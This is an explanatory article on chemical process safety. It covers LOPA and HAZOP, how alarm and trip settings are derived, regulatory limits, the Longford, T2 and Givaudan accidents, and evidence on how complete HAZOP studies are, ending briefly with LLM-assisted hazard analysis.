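LOPA multiplies the yearly frequency of a cause by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed. It then compares the product with a target that depends on how bad the accident would be. Matiti and colleagues' target for an accident that kills one to three people is once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. They assume that the wrong valve is opened 0.1 times a year, that the controller fails one time in ten, and that the bursting disc fails one time in a hundred:

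0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

The result equals the target. The team gave the alarm no credit in this calculation because it considered the other two safeguards sufficient.

The HAZOP worksheet for the same scenario does credit the alarm, but it contains a slip. It rates frequencies in categories, each ten times as frequent as the one below. The plant's risk matrix defines category 6 as once in 100 years, but the team put the valve error there, although its frequency is once in ten years. The team then subtracted four categories for the three safeguards and arrived at once in a million years. Multiplying the LOPA figures, with another factor of 0.1 for the alarm, gives once in 100,000 years. Both results meet the target, so the slip did no harm here.

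With no margin in the LOPA result, small changes in the assumptions matter more:

- If people did the task slightly more than once a week, the cause would count as ten times as frequent and the scenario would miss its target.
- The alarm worksheet lists a second valve that someone could open in error, in a task people do about once a year. If that led to the same release, it would add 0.01 errors a year and bring the total to 0.00011, just above the target.
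- HSE's guidance on control systems tells assessors to treat a control system's failure as part of how an accident starts, and to give the system no credit for reducing risk. Without the controller, the frequency is 0.001 a year, ten times the target.

The alarm could make up for the missing controller. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, so the alarm would bring the frequency back to 0.0001. The alarm would need its own sensor, and the operator would need enough time to respond, which the evaporator provides.

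The second of these changes is too small to take seriously in a method as coarse as LOPA. In *Lessons Learned from Application of LOPA throughout the Process Lifecycle*, Bridges (2014), one of the two originators of the first book on LOPA, describes the method as approximating the risk from one cause and one consequence to an order of magnitude. He also stresses that LOPA does not find accident scenarios, which have to come from a HAZOP or a similar study. The originators expected analysts to use it on 1 to 5% of the scenarios a team found. Bridges thinks companies now use it far too often, and that a good HAZOP team's own judgment is usually at least as good. Matiti and colleagues used LOPA on almost every scenario that could kill someone.

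The LOPA calculation contains no pressures, so moving the alarm from 0.1 to 0.2 kg/cm² would not change the result. A setting affects LOPA only by determining whether a safeguard has time to work and can therefore be counted, so engineers have to derive the setting separately.

### Deriving a setting

The numbers in this example are invented. A reactor normally runs at 140°C and has a design limit of 180°C. If its cooling fails, the temperature rises by 2°C a minute. The trip takes two minutes to cut off the heating, so the reactor gains 4°C in that time. It gains another 6°C afterwards from heat already in the metal. The thermometer may also read 2°C too low. The trip setting is therefore:

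180 − 4 − 6 − 2 = 168°C

An operator needs ten minutes to respond before the trip acts. The temperature rises by 20°C in that time, so the alarm should be set at 148°C. That is 8°C above normal, which should be enough to prevent frequent false alarms.

Suppose the team finds a second cause, a valve that sticks open and lets in too much of one ingredient, which heats the reactor by 4°C a minute.

| | Cooling fails (2°C a minute) | Valve sticks open (4°C a minute) |
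|---|---|---|
| Design limit | 180°C | 180°C |
| Rise while the trip acts, 2 minutes | 4°C | 8°C |
| Overshoot | 6°C | 6°C |
| Instrument error | 2°C | 2°C |
| **Trip setting** | **168°C** | **164°C** |
| Rise while an operator responds, 10 minutes | 20°C | 40°C |
| **Alarm setting** | **148°C** | **124°C** |
| Normal temperature | 140°C | 140°C |

The trip has to move down to 164°C. The alarm would have to move to 124°C, below the normal temperature, where it would sound all the time. Even an alarm at 140°C would leave only six minutes before the trip. The plant can still install an alarm, but it cannot rely on an operator to stop this cause. The lower trip also means that the alarm for the slower cause has to drop from 148°C to 144°C, where ordinary fluctuations are more likely to set it off.

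If the team had missed the stuck valve, it would have left the trip at 168°C. With the thermometer reading 2°C low, the trip would start to act at a true temperature of 170°C. The reactor would gain 8°C while the trip worked and 6°C afterwards, reaching 184°C, which is 4°C over the design limit, even though the trip worked as designed. The trip setting therefore depends on which causes the team lists, even when the design limit and the equipment stay the same.

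How fast a cause acts also affects how reliable the trip has to be. Suppose each cause occurs once in ten years and the target for each is once in 10,000 years. For the slower cause, an alarm that fails one time in ten and a trip that fails one time in a hundred are enough. For the faster one, the alarm doesn't count, so the plant needs either a trip that fails one time in a thousand or another safeguard, such as a relief valve, in addition to the original trip.

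The time allowed for the operator to respond matters just as much. With the 20-minute minimum that Akintoye and Harrow cite, even the slower cause would need an alarm at 128°C, and designers could not rely on an alarm for either cause.

### Two trips on one steam pipe

At a British refinery, different causes led to different settings. In PTQ, Gould describes new equipment there that sprays water into steam to cool it to 230°C before it enters an old pipe with a design limit of 280°C. The water came from a high-pressure supply and a medium-pressure supply. If both failed, the steam would overheat the pipe, and a trip would have to shut the steam off. If only the high-pressure supply failed, the control system might compensate by drawing more water from the other. The engineers wanted to let it do so before any trip, because recovering from an unnecessary trip could take several shifts.

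The engineers simulated both failures, assuming that the control system did not respond. With only the high-pressure supply lost, the steam passed 280°C after 44 seconds and leveled off at 393°C. The pipe wall warmed more slowly and took 6 minutes 56 seconds to reach 280°C. Their solution, described in PTQ, was a trip that activates if the steam stays above 280°C for five minutes. That leaves 1 minute 12 seconds to shut the valve before the wall reaches 280°C, and they estimated that the trip would need 15 to 60 seconds.

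With both supplies lost, the pipe reached its limit after only 5 minutes 6 seconds. The engineers added a second trip, set at 400°C with no delay, just above the 393°C at which the steam leveled off in the milder failure. This setting can be 120°C above the pipe's design limit because the trip measures the temperature of the steam, while the limit applies to the metal. According to PTQ, the steam reached 400°C after 3 minutes 47 seconds, which left 1 minute 19 seconds for the valve to close.

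The delayed trip could not have protected the pipe against both failures. When both supplies failed, the steam passed 280°C after six seconds. The five-minute delay would therefore have ended at 5 minutes 6 seconds, just as the pipe reached its limit and before the valve started to close.

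## Whether limits come out of the study or go into it

Engineers work backwards from a design limit to a trip setting, so they need the design limit first. This casts some doubt on HAZOP as a source of limits. If a team has to know what the plant can withstand before it can judge a deviation, at least some limits go into the study instead of coming out of it.

The US rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires an employer to compile written information about a process before conducting any hazard analysis of it. This information must include safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. HAZOP is one of six named methods the employer may then use for the analysis. The rule lists seven subjects the analysis must address, including earlier incidents, human factors and what happens if safeguards fail,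 but setting limits is not among them.

### Two kinds of limit in one rule

The rule uses "limits" for two different things. The safe limits that an employer compiles in advance are design limits, as the safety consultancy SAFTENG explains. For a pressure vessel, they include the maximum allowable working pressure, the maximum temperature, and the minimum design metal temperature, below which the metal may become too brittle. Operating limits appear in a later paragraph on operating procedures, under which the employer has to state what happens if the process goes outside those limits and how operators should bring it back.

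The required order applies only to the safe limits. Operating limits have to be consistent with the safe limits, but the rule doesn't prohibit an employer from using a HAZOP to set the operating limits. On the fuel tank, for example, the engineers could read the design limit from the drawings, but the alarm level also depended on the filling rate and the operator's response time.

Even safe limits are not always set before the hazard analysis. Where the original technical information no longer exists, the eCFR text lets the employer develop it together with the analysis. The rule also requires employers to evaluate the consequences of deviations before the analysis starts, although working out those consequences is a large part of a HAZOP team's work. Klein and Thompson, in Chemical Processing, advise companies to check this earlier evaluation against the hazard analysis. Employers must revalidate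 the analysis at least every five years and update the safe limits whenever a change to the plant affects them. A later study may therefore start from limits that the company changed because of an earlier one.

### Sutton's definition of a deviation

Ian Sutton's textbook *Process Hazards Analysis* (Sutton Technical Books, 2003) gives a more basic reason for setting limits before the study. Sutton wants the plant's designers to set a safe range for every critical variable. A deviation then means leaving that range, and anything outside it is unsafe by definition. Without the range, a team can reason in circles. Someone asks whether high temperature could cause an accident, someone else asks what counts as high, and the only available answer is a temperature that could cause an accident. Sutton blames this circularity for much of people's frustration with hazard analysis.

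The circle arises partly from how deviation is defined. HAZOP teams usually define it as a departure from design intent, which may begin well inside the safe range, as "more level" does on the fuel tank. A team can therefore ask what might push a temperature above its intended range, and how far, without knowing where the danger starts. But it still needs a safe limit to finish the row, because it has to decide whether the temperature it expects would damage anything.

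Sutton's own example shows how varied the origins of these numbers can be. A tank supplies a pump, which fills a pressure vessel:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the tank | 10% | 95% | Below the lower limit, the pumps could suffer damage and leak |
| Flow through the pumps | 500 kg/h | 3,000 kg/h | The upper limit is the most the pumps can deliver |
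| Pressure in the vessel | 0 bar gauge | 12 bar gauge | The upper limit is the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure; the lower one is arbitrary |
| Temperature in the vessel | −10°C | 250°C | The metal may crack in the cold |

The limit of 3,000 kg/h reflects the pumps' capacity, so a team would still have to ask whether that much flow is dangerous. The lower pressure limit is a cautious guess, because the vessel wasn't designed to withstand a vacuum and nobody knows how much it could take.

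Sutton concedes that the people running many plants don't know the safe limits. At older plants, they may have lost the design values or never received them. The designers of a new plant may supply targets for normal operation without saying how far the plant can safely depart from them. Often the only way to find the true limit would be to exceed it.

In such cases, Sutton allows the HAZOP team to estimate a limit from experience. An operator might recall that the temperature in a reactor once rose above 225°C and nearly melted the catalyst. The team could take 225°C as a rough limit and perhaps set the working value at 220°C to leave a margin. The limit then comes out of the study, but the evidence for it is an earlier near miss that the HAZOP only brought to light. Sutton thinks such an estimate is probably quite accurate. This approach is less helpful for conditions that the plant has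 never reached, because nobody has a near miss to remember.

### What the study adds

The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) instead describes hazard analysis during process development as helping to establish operating limits.

A HAZOP can show which quantities need a limit. Klein and Thompson tell auditors to search the HAZOP worksheets for deviations that could lead to a hazardous event. If high flow could cause a leak, the plant's table of limits should have an entry for high flow. Auditors can use safeguards the same way. If the worksheet lists a relief valve, the table should have a limit for pressure. But the Chemical Processing article says that hazard analyses typically don't contain the limits, so auditors have to take the values from the design information.

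The guide word then shows whether the plant needs a maximum or a minimum, and the list of causes affects the setting, as the stuck valve did in the invented reactor example. The study can also reveal that an existing alarm leaves too little time to respond to one of the causes. The team can do all of this without finding a new design limit.

The design limit itself depends on thinking about deviations. SAFTENG points out that process designers have to predict abnormal conditions as well as normal ones before they choose equipment that can survive them. If a HAZOP on a new plant turns up a higher pressure than they expected, they can still order a stronger vessel. Once the vessel is installed, its strength is fixed and the HAZOP team has to look it up.

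### What auditors find

Whether limits are set before or after the study would matter little if companies kept design limits, operating limits and safeguard settings separate, but many do not. The abstract of *Addressing Common PSM Audit Findings on Operating Limits and Safe Limits* (Klein and Thompson, 2021), a conference paper, lists problems with limits among the most frequent findings. American plants covered by the PSM rule must audit their compliance every three years, so those already running in 1992 had been through seven to nine audits by the time of the paper. Klein and Thompson rely on their own experience as consultants and give no counts, so their evidence shows that the problem persists but not how common it is.

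Some plants have only one set of limits, often not labeled as safe or operating limits. The safe limits are missing more often than the operating limits. Other plants have both sets but leave out important quantities, such as reactor temperature. Chemical Processing traces many of these gaps to staff who draw up the table of limits without looking at the hazard analysis. *Tying-It All Together* (2018), the abstract of a talk to chemical engineers, describes a similar split, in which control engineers may review the alarms while operations staff set the operating limits separately, and the two groups can end up with conflicting numbers.

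Some plants point to their alarm and relief valve settings when an auditor asks for their limits. But companies choose many alarm settings to protect product quality, so those settings may have nothing to do with safety. Even a safety alarm setting is a poor substitute for a limit. If the staff of the fuel depot recorded the alarm level of 19.22 meters as the tank's limit, an engineer who later wanted to check the alarm would be comparing it with itself. The engineer needs the design limit of 19.5 meters to tell whether the alarm leaves enough time.

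Keeping the values separate lets people notice when they conflict. Klein and Thompson give the example of a table that lists a safe limit of 100 psi for a vessel whose relief valve opens at 150 psi. Either the table is wrong or the valve opens too late. If staff had copied the valve's setting into the table, they would see 150 psi in both places and have no reason to investigate.

Auditors also find tables that give "lifting the relief valve" as the consequence of high pressure. Lihou warned HAZOP teams against this mistake of assuming that the safeguard works. Klein and Thompson want the table to give the worst case instead, such as a burst vessel and a toxic release, along with its effects on workers.

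### Longford: a limit that nobody was watching

On September 25, 1998, the people running Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, didn't know they were approaching a design limit of their equipment. A heat exchanger broke open and released a cloud of hydrocarbons, which caught fire. Two employees died and eight were injured. Homes and businesses across Victoria lost gas for about two weeks.

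The exchanger used hot oil to warm a colder stream of oil. *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice* (O'Meara, 2001) gives its normal temperatures. The colder stream entered at 60°C and left at 100°C, while the hot oil entered at 230°C and left at 120°C. Nobody expected the vessel to get colder than its surroundings.

That morning, the pumps that circulated the hot oil stopped, but the cold stream kept flowing. The exchanger cooled far below its minimum design temperature. The Victorian coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, put it as low as −48°C, while an incident summary by the Lloyd's Market Association, an insurance body, gives −42°C. The steel was brittle at such temperatures. After about four hours, workers restarted the pumps. The hot oil heated the cold metal suddenly, and the stress cracked it.

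A HAZOP team would have found this hazard through an ordinary deviation. "No flow" of hot oil leads to "less temperature" in the exchanger because the cold stream continues. The team would then have needed to know how cold the exchanger could safely get, which was already in the vessel's design. The study would have given them a reason to look it up, and shown that a vessel everyone thought of as hot needed a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one.

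Other protections were missing besides that lower limit. The exchanger's temperature recorder was broken, and O'Meara notes that it couldn't register temperatures below zero anyway. The Royal Commission into the accident found that the operating manual gave no safe temperatures for the exchanger and no procedure for a loss of hot oil. Esso had moved its engineers to Melbourne several years earlier, and the commission concluded, in a passage the coroner quotes, that nobody on site that day had expert knowledge of the equipment's metallurgical limits.

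Thick ice on the pipework was a visible warning. According to the judge who sentenced Esso, only one man there understood the danger. He was a maintenance fitter who had learned about it in the navy, and he left just before the explosion.

Esso carried out HAZOPs on the two newer gas plants at Longford in 1994, and on the crude oil plant in 1995. It planned one for the oldest gas plant, where the exchanger stood, and budgeted for it from 1995 to 1998, but never carried it out. A broader risk assessment of that plant in 1994 concentrated on mechanical failures and operator errors. The Royal Commission noted that the assessment did not use scenarios such as "low temperatures" or "no flow".

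Three separate inquiries considered whether a HAZOP would have made a difference:

- The Royal Commission concluded that, after a HAZOP, operators and supervisors would not have remained ignorant of the dangers of losing the hot oil, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999).
- Specialists from Exxon, Esso's parent company, wrote in an internal report that a detailed study would most likely have identified the hazard. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999), they added that an automatic system to protect against low temperatures might have prevented the accident, but that industry practice did not require one when Esso built the plant in the 1960s.
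- A jury convicted Esso of failing to carry out an adequate hazard analysis, one of 11 charges on which it found the company guilty.

The trial tested the claim most directly. O'Meara explains that the prosecution had to prove that the hazard existed and that Esso had failed to use a practicable way to identify it. The judge also required the prosecution to name the method, and it named HAZOP. It argued that a competent team could be expected, beyond reasonable doubt, to find the hazard. An expert witness for Esso replied that nobody can predict or guarantee what a HAZOP team will find, because so much depends on its members. The jury sided with the prosecution.

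All three judgments came after the accident, when everyone knew which hazard the team should have found. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that people often overlook the danger of metal becoming brittle in the cold, which gives some support to Esso's witness. A verdict also settles what the law expects of a company, not how often HAZOP teams succeed. Still, Exxon's specialists had little to gain from saying that a study would probably have worked. The team also needed only to notice that one flow could stop, see that the vessel would get cold, and compare that temperature with a value in the vessel's design data.

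### T2 Laboratories: a limit that nobody had measured

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive. The first step in making it was to react molten sodium with an organic liquid in the solvent diglyme. On December 19, 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the reactor exploded. Four people died and 32 were injured, most of them at neighboring businesses.

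The operators melted the sodium at 99°C, turned off the heating at about 149°C, and started the cooling at about 182°C. The CSB concluded that the cooling had failed. The mixture kept getting hotter, and above about 199°C, only 17°C above where cooling normally started, the sodium began to react with the diglyme. This second reaction released much more energy than the first, and the owners probably didn't know it existed.

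One of T2's design consultants had recommended a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that the company ever held one. The CSB lists several single failures that could have stopped the cooling, including a supply valve that closed, a drain valve that stayed open, a blocked pipe and a faulty temperature reading. A team that applied "no flow" to the cooling water could have identified all of these by reading the drawings and talking to the operators. It could also have seen that the reactor had no emergency source of cooling.

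The next column of the worksheet is for the consequence. To fill it in, the team would have needed to know how hot the reactor could get without cooling and what the chemicals would do at that temperature. That information was not in the drawings. When the CSB searched the literature, it found little on the process apart from patents, and nothing on the hazards of this particular reaction. The most valuable result of a HAZOP would therefore have been a recommendation to do a test. The CSB considers it likely that a comprehensive study would have shown the need to test how much heat the reaction gave off and how fast, and to establish what the cooling and relief systems could handle.

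After the explosion, the CSB had a laboratory do the tests, using T2's ingredients sealed in small test cells. The intended reaction began to heat the mixture at about 177°C. Once the temperature passed 199°C, the second reaction took over and the test cells burst. The temperature rose at about 1,300°C a minute and the pressure at about 2,200 bar a minute, too fast for any operator or trip to have responded in time.

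One of T2's owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor, mainly to see how much product the process would yield. The temperature never went above 193°C, 6°C below the point where the second reaction starts. If T2 had set its limit at the highest temperature it had tested, the limit would have been below that point only by luck. Nobody would have known why the limit mattered or how little room there was above it.

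The small reactor was also a poor guide to cooling, because it sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling, while the full-size one needed cooling in its first step. Part of the reason is size. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 liters. For vessels of the same shape, surface area per liter is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume, so each liter in the production reactor had about a twenty-first as much wall to lose heat through as in a one-liter reactor. A test result that is accurate for the laboratory reactor can therefore be unsafe to use for the plant.

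The pressure relief setting shows most clearly why equipment data alone could not supply the right limit. Specialists had rated the refurbished reactor for 600 psi (about 41 bar), and T2 had set its rupture disk (bursting disc) to open at 400 psi, well below that rating. The CSB calculated that once the second reaction began, a relief device set at 400 psi would probably have opened too late, whatever its size. The same disk set at 75 psi, an eighth of the vessel's rating, would probably have prevented the second reaction by letting the solvent boil away during the first, taking heat and reactants with it.

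T2 had sized the disk for the hydrogen that the process gave off in normal operation. A HAZOP could have raised the question of whether the disk would also be large enough if cooling failed, but answering it took measurements of the reaction and then a calculation.

T2 is weaker evidence for HAZOP than Longford. A team at Longford could have looked up the missing number, while a team at T2 would have had to recognize that nobody knew it and persuade the company to pay for tests. Neither of T2's owners had worked with reactive chemical processes before, and a team made up only of T2's own staff might have written that a cooling failure would spoil the batch and moved on. But the team would have had some strong hints, because three of the first ten production batches had heated up unexpectedly and one of them had run out of control. T2 responded by changing the recipe, and later made its batches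 a third larger without any recorded analysis of the hazards.

The American rule would not have required T2 to find the number first either, because the company used none of the chemicals on the rule's list and regulators determined that the mixture in the first step did not meet the definition of a flammable liquid.

### Limits without reasons

A more recent accident shows that people also need to know what the limits are for. The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) covers a November 2024 explosion at a caramel coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. A vent valve stuck closed, trapping gas from the sugar mixture. As the pressure and temperature rose, the sugar decomposed faster and produced more gas. The relief system opened at 75 psi, the reactor's maximum allowable working pressure, but it needed to be four times larger to prevent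 the rupture. The last recorded pressure peak was 237 psi.

The plant had set safe operating limits for temperature and pressure, and its procedures required everyone to evacuate if the reactor exceeded them. No alarm alerted the operators when it did. Their training had not made clear how dangerous this was, so they stayed to look for the fault. Two of them died when the control room, 40 feet from the reactor, collapsed.

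Tests in 2012 had revealed a reaction hazard in one of the plant's other products, but the company later lost track of the findings. The CSB also found that the plant had not conducted hazard reviews or clearly documented its hazards and safeguards. A HAZOP worksheet that linked the pressure limit to a burst reactor would have given the operators a reason to leave. It could not have shown how large the relief system had to be, because that depended on how fast the sugar produced gas.

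### What comes from where

HAZOP is useful for identifying which limits a plant needs and why, but it is a poor source of their values, apart from the occasional estimate based on an operator's experience. The table shows this division of work.

| What engineers need to know | What the HAZOP supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity needs a limit, and whether it is a maximum or a minimum | The deviation, such as "less temperature" at Longford | A full description of the design intent |
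| What could push the quantity toward the limit | A list of causes, such as the ways T2 could lose its cooling | Records of how often equipment and people fail |
| When the equipment could fail | A reason to check | Design codes and materials data, such as the minimum design temperature at Longford |
| When a dangerous reaction could start | A recommendation to test | Reaction tests, such as those that found T2's second reaction above 199°C |
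| How far and how fast the quantity would move | The failures to examine | Calculation, simulation or tests, adjusted for the size of the plant |
| How long a response takes | The alarm, trip or action the plant relies on | Timed exercises and equipment data |
| Where to set the alarm, trip or relief device | A check on whether an existing setting suits every cause | A calculation that combines the values above |
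| What happens if the process passes the limit | The consequence, assuming the safeguards fail | Estimates of how far a fire, explosion or toxic release would reach |

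## What share of hazards a HAZOP finds

A HAZOP would have helped at Longford only if the team had noticed that the exchanger could get too cold. If a team misses a hazard, the plant has no limit to guard against it unless one set for another reason happens to cover it. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness as the extent to which a team has identified and documented all credible hazard scenarios.

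A team can consider every deviation and still miss hazards. After writing "less temperature" on a worksheet, someone must still work out what could cool the vessel and what the cold would do to it. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They credit HAZOP with considering a high proportion of the possible deviations, but warn that a team may not recognize a cause or consequence of a deviation it is considering. The team often has another chance to do so, because the same scenario often comes up under more than one deviation. However, the repetition can bore people, who then suggest fewer causes.

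Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real plant, so researchers cannot directly measure what share of them a HAZOP finds. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, argues that HAZOP cannot establish whether a team has thought of everything or, if it has, how it knows. Researchers have instead compared HAZOP findings with past accidents, expert lists, a second team's findings and the safeguards on a drawing. Their results range from less than a quarter to 95%, largely because each comparison counts something different.

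### Hazards that had already caused accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 disturbances and accidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors a plant-wide analysis would have identified, considering four methods: HAZOP, one for errors in people's actions, one for component failures, and one for management failures.

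Suokas and Pyy put the overall share at 55%. The share was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and 33% for management and information factors. The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and cases where operators misread the state of the process. Suokas and Pyy expected an analysis to cover management factors mostly in general terms. For example, a team might note that training matters without finding the gap in training that led to a particular accident.

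These percentages are judgments about what studies would have found if they had been held, made by people who already knew what had gone wrong. The Longford jury was in the same position. The overall figure also combines four methods, so it does not measure HAZOP alone.

Suokas had tested HAZOP separately in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report the results:

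- HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.
- It identified 89% of the hazards within its intended scope that any method in the experiment had found.
- In only one of three experiments did the agreement between independent analysts reach 100% for hazards. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations and permanent features of the workplace that could contribute to accidents.

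Suokas attributes many omissions to HAZOP's search procedure, which relies on judgment and rules of thumb, so different teams can reach different answers.

Accident records are a sensible test because the hazards in them were real, but they mostly contain events that happen fairly often. The liquefied gas plant's target for a fatal accident was once in 10,000 years, so a few plants observed for a few decades would probably never have one. Rushton and colleagues similarly argue that even 15 years of satisfactory operation at an existing installation would not show that its trips are good enough. The 71% is therefore weak evidence about rare accidents, which are the main reason for many trips and relief valves.

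Mukharror and colleagues cite research in which incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5% of incidents. That figure includes plants that had never done a hazard analysis, so it doesn't measure how often a HAZOP team overlooks something.

### Eight teams with the same drawing

Mukharror and colleagues gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing of a separator, a vessel that splits the output of an oil well into gas, oil and water. The teams' experience ranged from 4 to 19 years. Three process safety experts, each with more than 12 years in oil and gas, started from a table of causes in an American standard for offshore equipment and agreed on a list of 54 valid scenarios for the vessel.

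The best team found 19 of the 54 scenarios, the worst found 13, and the average was 29.2%. Mukharror and colleagues compare this average with 22% in an earlier Danish study, *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982).

The 54 scenarios fall into 18 combinations of a hazard and its general cause. The teams' worksheets covered them very unevenly:

| Number of teams | What they recorded |
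|---|---|
| 8 | Too much pressure because of a blocked outlet |
| 5 | Too much liquid because of a blocked liquid outlet |
| 4 | Gas escaping through the liquid outlet because the level control failed |
| 3 | Too much liquid because the level control failed |
| 3 | A leak caused by vibration |
| 1 | Five other combinations, including too little pressure because the pressure control failed |
| 0 | Eight other combinations, including corrosion, erosion, expansion of heated contents, and temperatures that were too high or too low |

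Every team thought of a blocked outlet, a standard example of "more pressure". None recorded a temperature hazard, although temperature is a basic HAZOP parameter.

The low average partly reflects strict scoring. A team received credit only if its worksheet fully stated both the hazard and the cause. A team that discussed corrosion but left it to the maintenance department scored the same as one that never thought of it. More generally, when a HAZOP team records only the items that call for action, a reader cannot tell whether it missed a hazard or found it and was satisfied with the protection. The separator scores also weight minor and fatal scenarios equally, and they cover only one vessel.

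Even if the 29% average is accurate, fewer than 71% of the necessary limits may be missing, because one limit can protect against several hazards. One team's worksheet lists an alarm at 12 bar, a trip at 13.5 bar and a relief valve to protect against a blocked gas outlet. The same devices would respond if heat expanded the contents and raised the pressure. A team can therefore miss several causes of high pressure without leaving the vessel unprotected, as long as it finds one.

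The protection may still be inadequate for the causes the study missed. The worksheet describes the relief valve as sized for a blocked outlet, and another cause might need a larger valve. A faster cause might need a lower trip setting, as the stuck valve did in the invented reactor example. The gap for temperature is larger, because if nobody thinks of a way for the vessel to get too cold, the study gives the plant no reason to set a minimum temperature limit.

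### What two teams both missed

The most favorable figures come from the Process Improvement Institute, an American consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. About 80% of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found.

The consultancy does not give the number of sites or scenarios. It also restricts the result to studies with an experienced leader, expert members, accurate drawings and good procedures. These conditions are reasonable, but they make it hard to disprove the consultancy's broader claim that a well-run HAZOP finds nearly all major accidents in advance. After an accident, an investigator can usually find a condition that the study did not meet.

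A comparison of two teams also cannot directly show what both of them missed. Caseley and colleagues estimate this with a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some animals, tags them and lets them go, then catches a second group. If half of the second group have tags, the first group was probably about half of the population. For hazards, the first team's list serves as the tagged group:

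Estimated total = (hazards team A found × hazards team B found) ÷ hazards both found

If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40. Together the teams found 35, so there are probably about five that neither team found.

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to two companies competing for a British Ministry of Defence contract. Both were designing equipment for a land vehicle to the same requirements. The companies used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent almost the same time on related safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours. Independent safety auditors compared their lists of hazards halfway through the design phase and again at the end. The midpoint figures below leave out some optional features that the project later abandoned.

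| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards company 1 found | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards company 2 found | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards both found | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including those both missed | 67.5 | 46.9 |

At the end, each company had found an estimated 85 to 88% of the hazards, and together they had missed about one. At the midpoint, they had missed an estimated 11 or 12.

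The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a different auditor made each comparison and had to decide which hazards were the same. "Exposure to excessive noise" was easy to match with "high audible noise level", but matching was harder when one company wrote "human error" and the other listed stress, poor training and inadequate manuals separately. An auditor who accepted looser matches would find more of them and therefore a lower total. Some differences were legitimate because the companies had designed different equipment, but others were plainly omissions. For instance, only one list included excessive vibration, and only the other included poor ventilation.

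The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues warn that a careless team may find only the obvious hazards, which the other team will have found too. The large overlap then makes both lists look nearly complete.

The separator study shows how large this error can be. On average, each team recorded 3.5 of the 18 combinations, and any two teams had about 1.8 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 3.5 × 3.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 7. Two typical teams would find about five combinations between them and conclude that they had missed about two, although by the experts' count they had missed about 13.

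The same problem affects the Process Improvement Institute's 5%. If its teams had missed major scenarios independently, both would have missed a given scenario only once in 400 times (5% of 5%). But people who learned the method from the same books and read the same drawings are likely to share blind spots. The overlap shows that a second team would add little, but both teams could still have missed many scenarios.

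Two teams that find the same hazard may still disagree about how serious it is. The defense contractors gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two of the others, one company rated the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of the differences came from the designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials. In a process plant, a disagreement like this would change the LOPA target.

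### Operations and safeguards that teams leave out

The Process Improvement Institute considers most of these shortcomings minor compared with the failure to study start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It estimates that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen during such non-routine work, and that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not cover this work properly. The institute sells HAZOPs and so has an interest in recommending more of them, but other evidence supports its view. Rushton and colleagues judged some offshore companies' procedures deficient in covering non-routine work, and maintenance errors were among the hardest factors to identify in the incidents Suokas and Pyy studied. The Torrance refinery exploded while workers were preparing for a repair, and the Longford exchanger broke when workers restarted the flow of hot oil.

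This kind of gap is easier to close than one caused by a lack of imagination. A team can check whether it has studied the shutdown procedure, even though it may not be able to list the scenarios it has missed. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

Mukharror's earlier work counted safeguards rather than hazards, whose total number is unknown. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) mainly compares the safeguards on the worksheets of 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities with those on the plants' drawings. The share that teams had listed ranged from about 12% to 83%. This share varied with the facilitator's experience, and plants tended to do better when they repeated the study.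 But in one of the experiments that Caseley and colleagues describe, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

A team can leave a relief valve off its worksheet without missing a hazard. It could also list every safeguard on the drawing and not notice that the designers had forgotten one.

### From component models to language models

Researchers have long tried to automate part of this work. *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction* (1985), a Finnish report, tested a program that traced unwanted events back to their possible causes. The program identified some causes more accurately than a HAZOP had. It also missed deviations, mainly because it could analyze only the behavior described in its models of the plant's components, and those models were incomplete.

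Large language models don't need such component models, because they draw on what they learned from text. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT with 78 questions about three versions of a simple water heater. The questions came from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) rather than HAZOP. STPA looks for unsafe control actions instead of deviations. A typical question was whether opening the inlet valve too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C.

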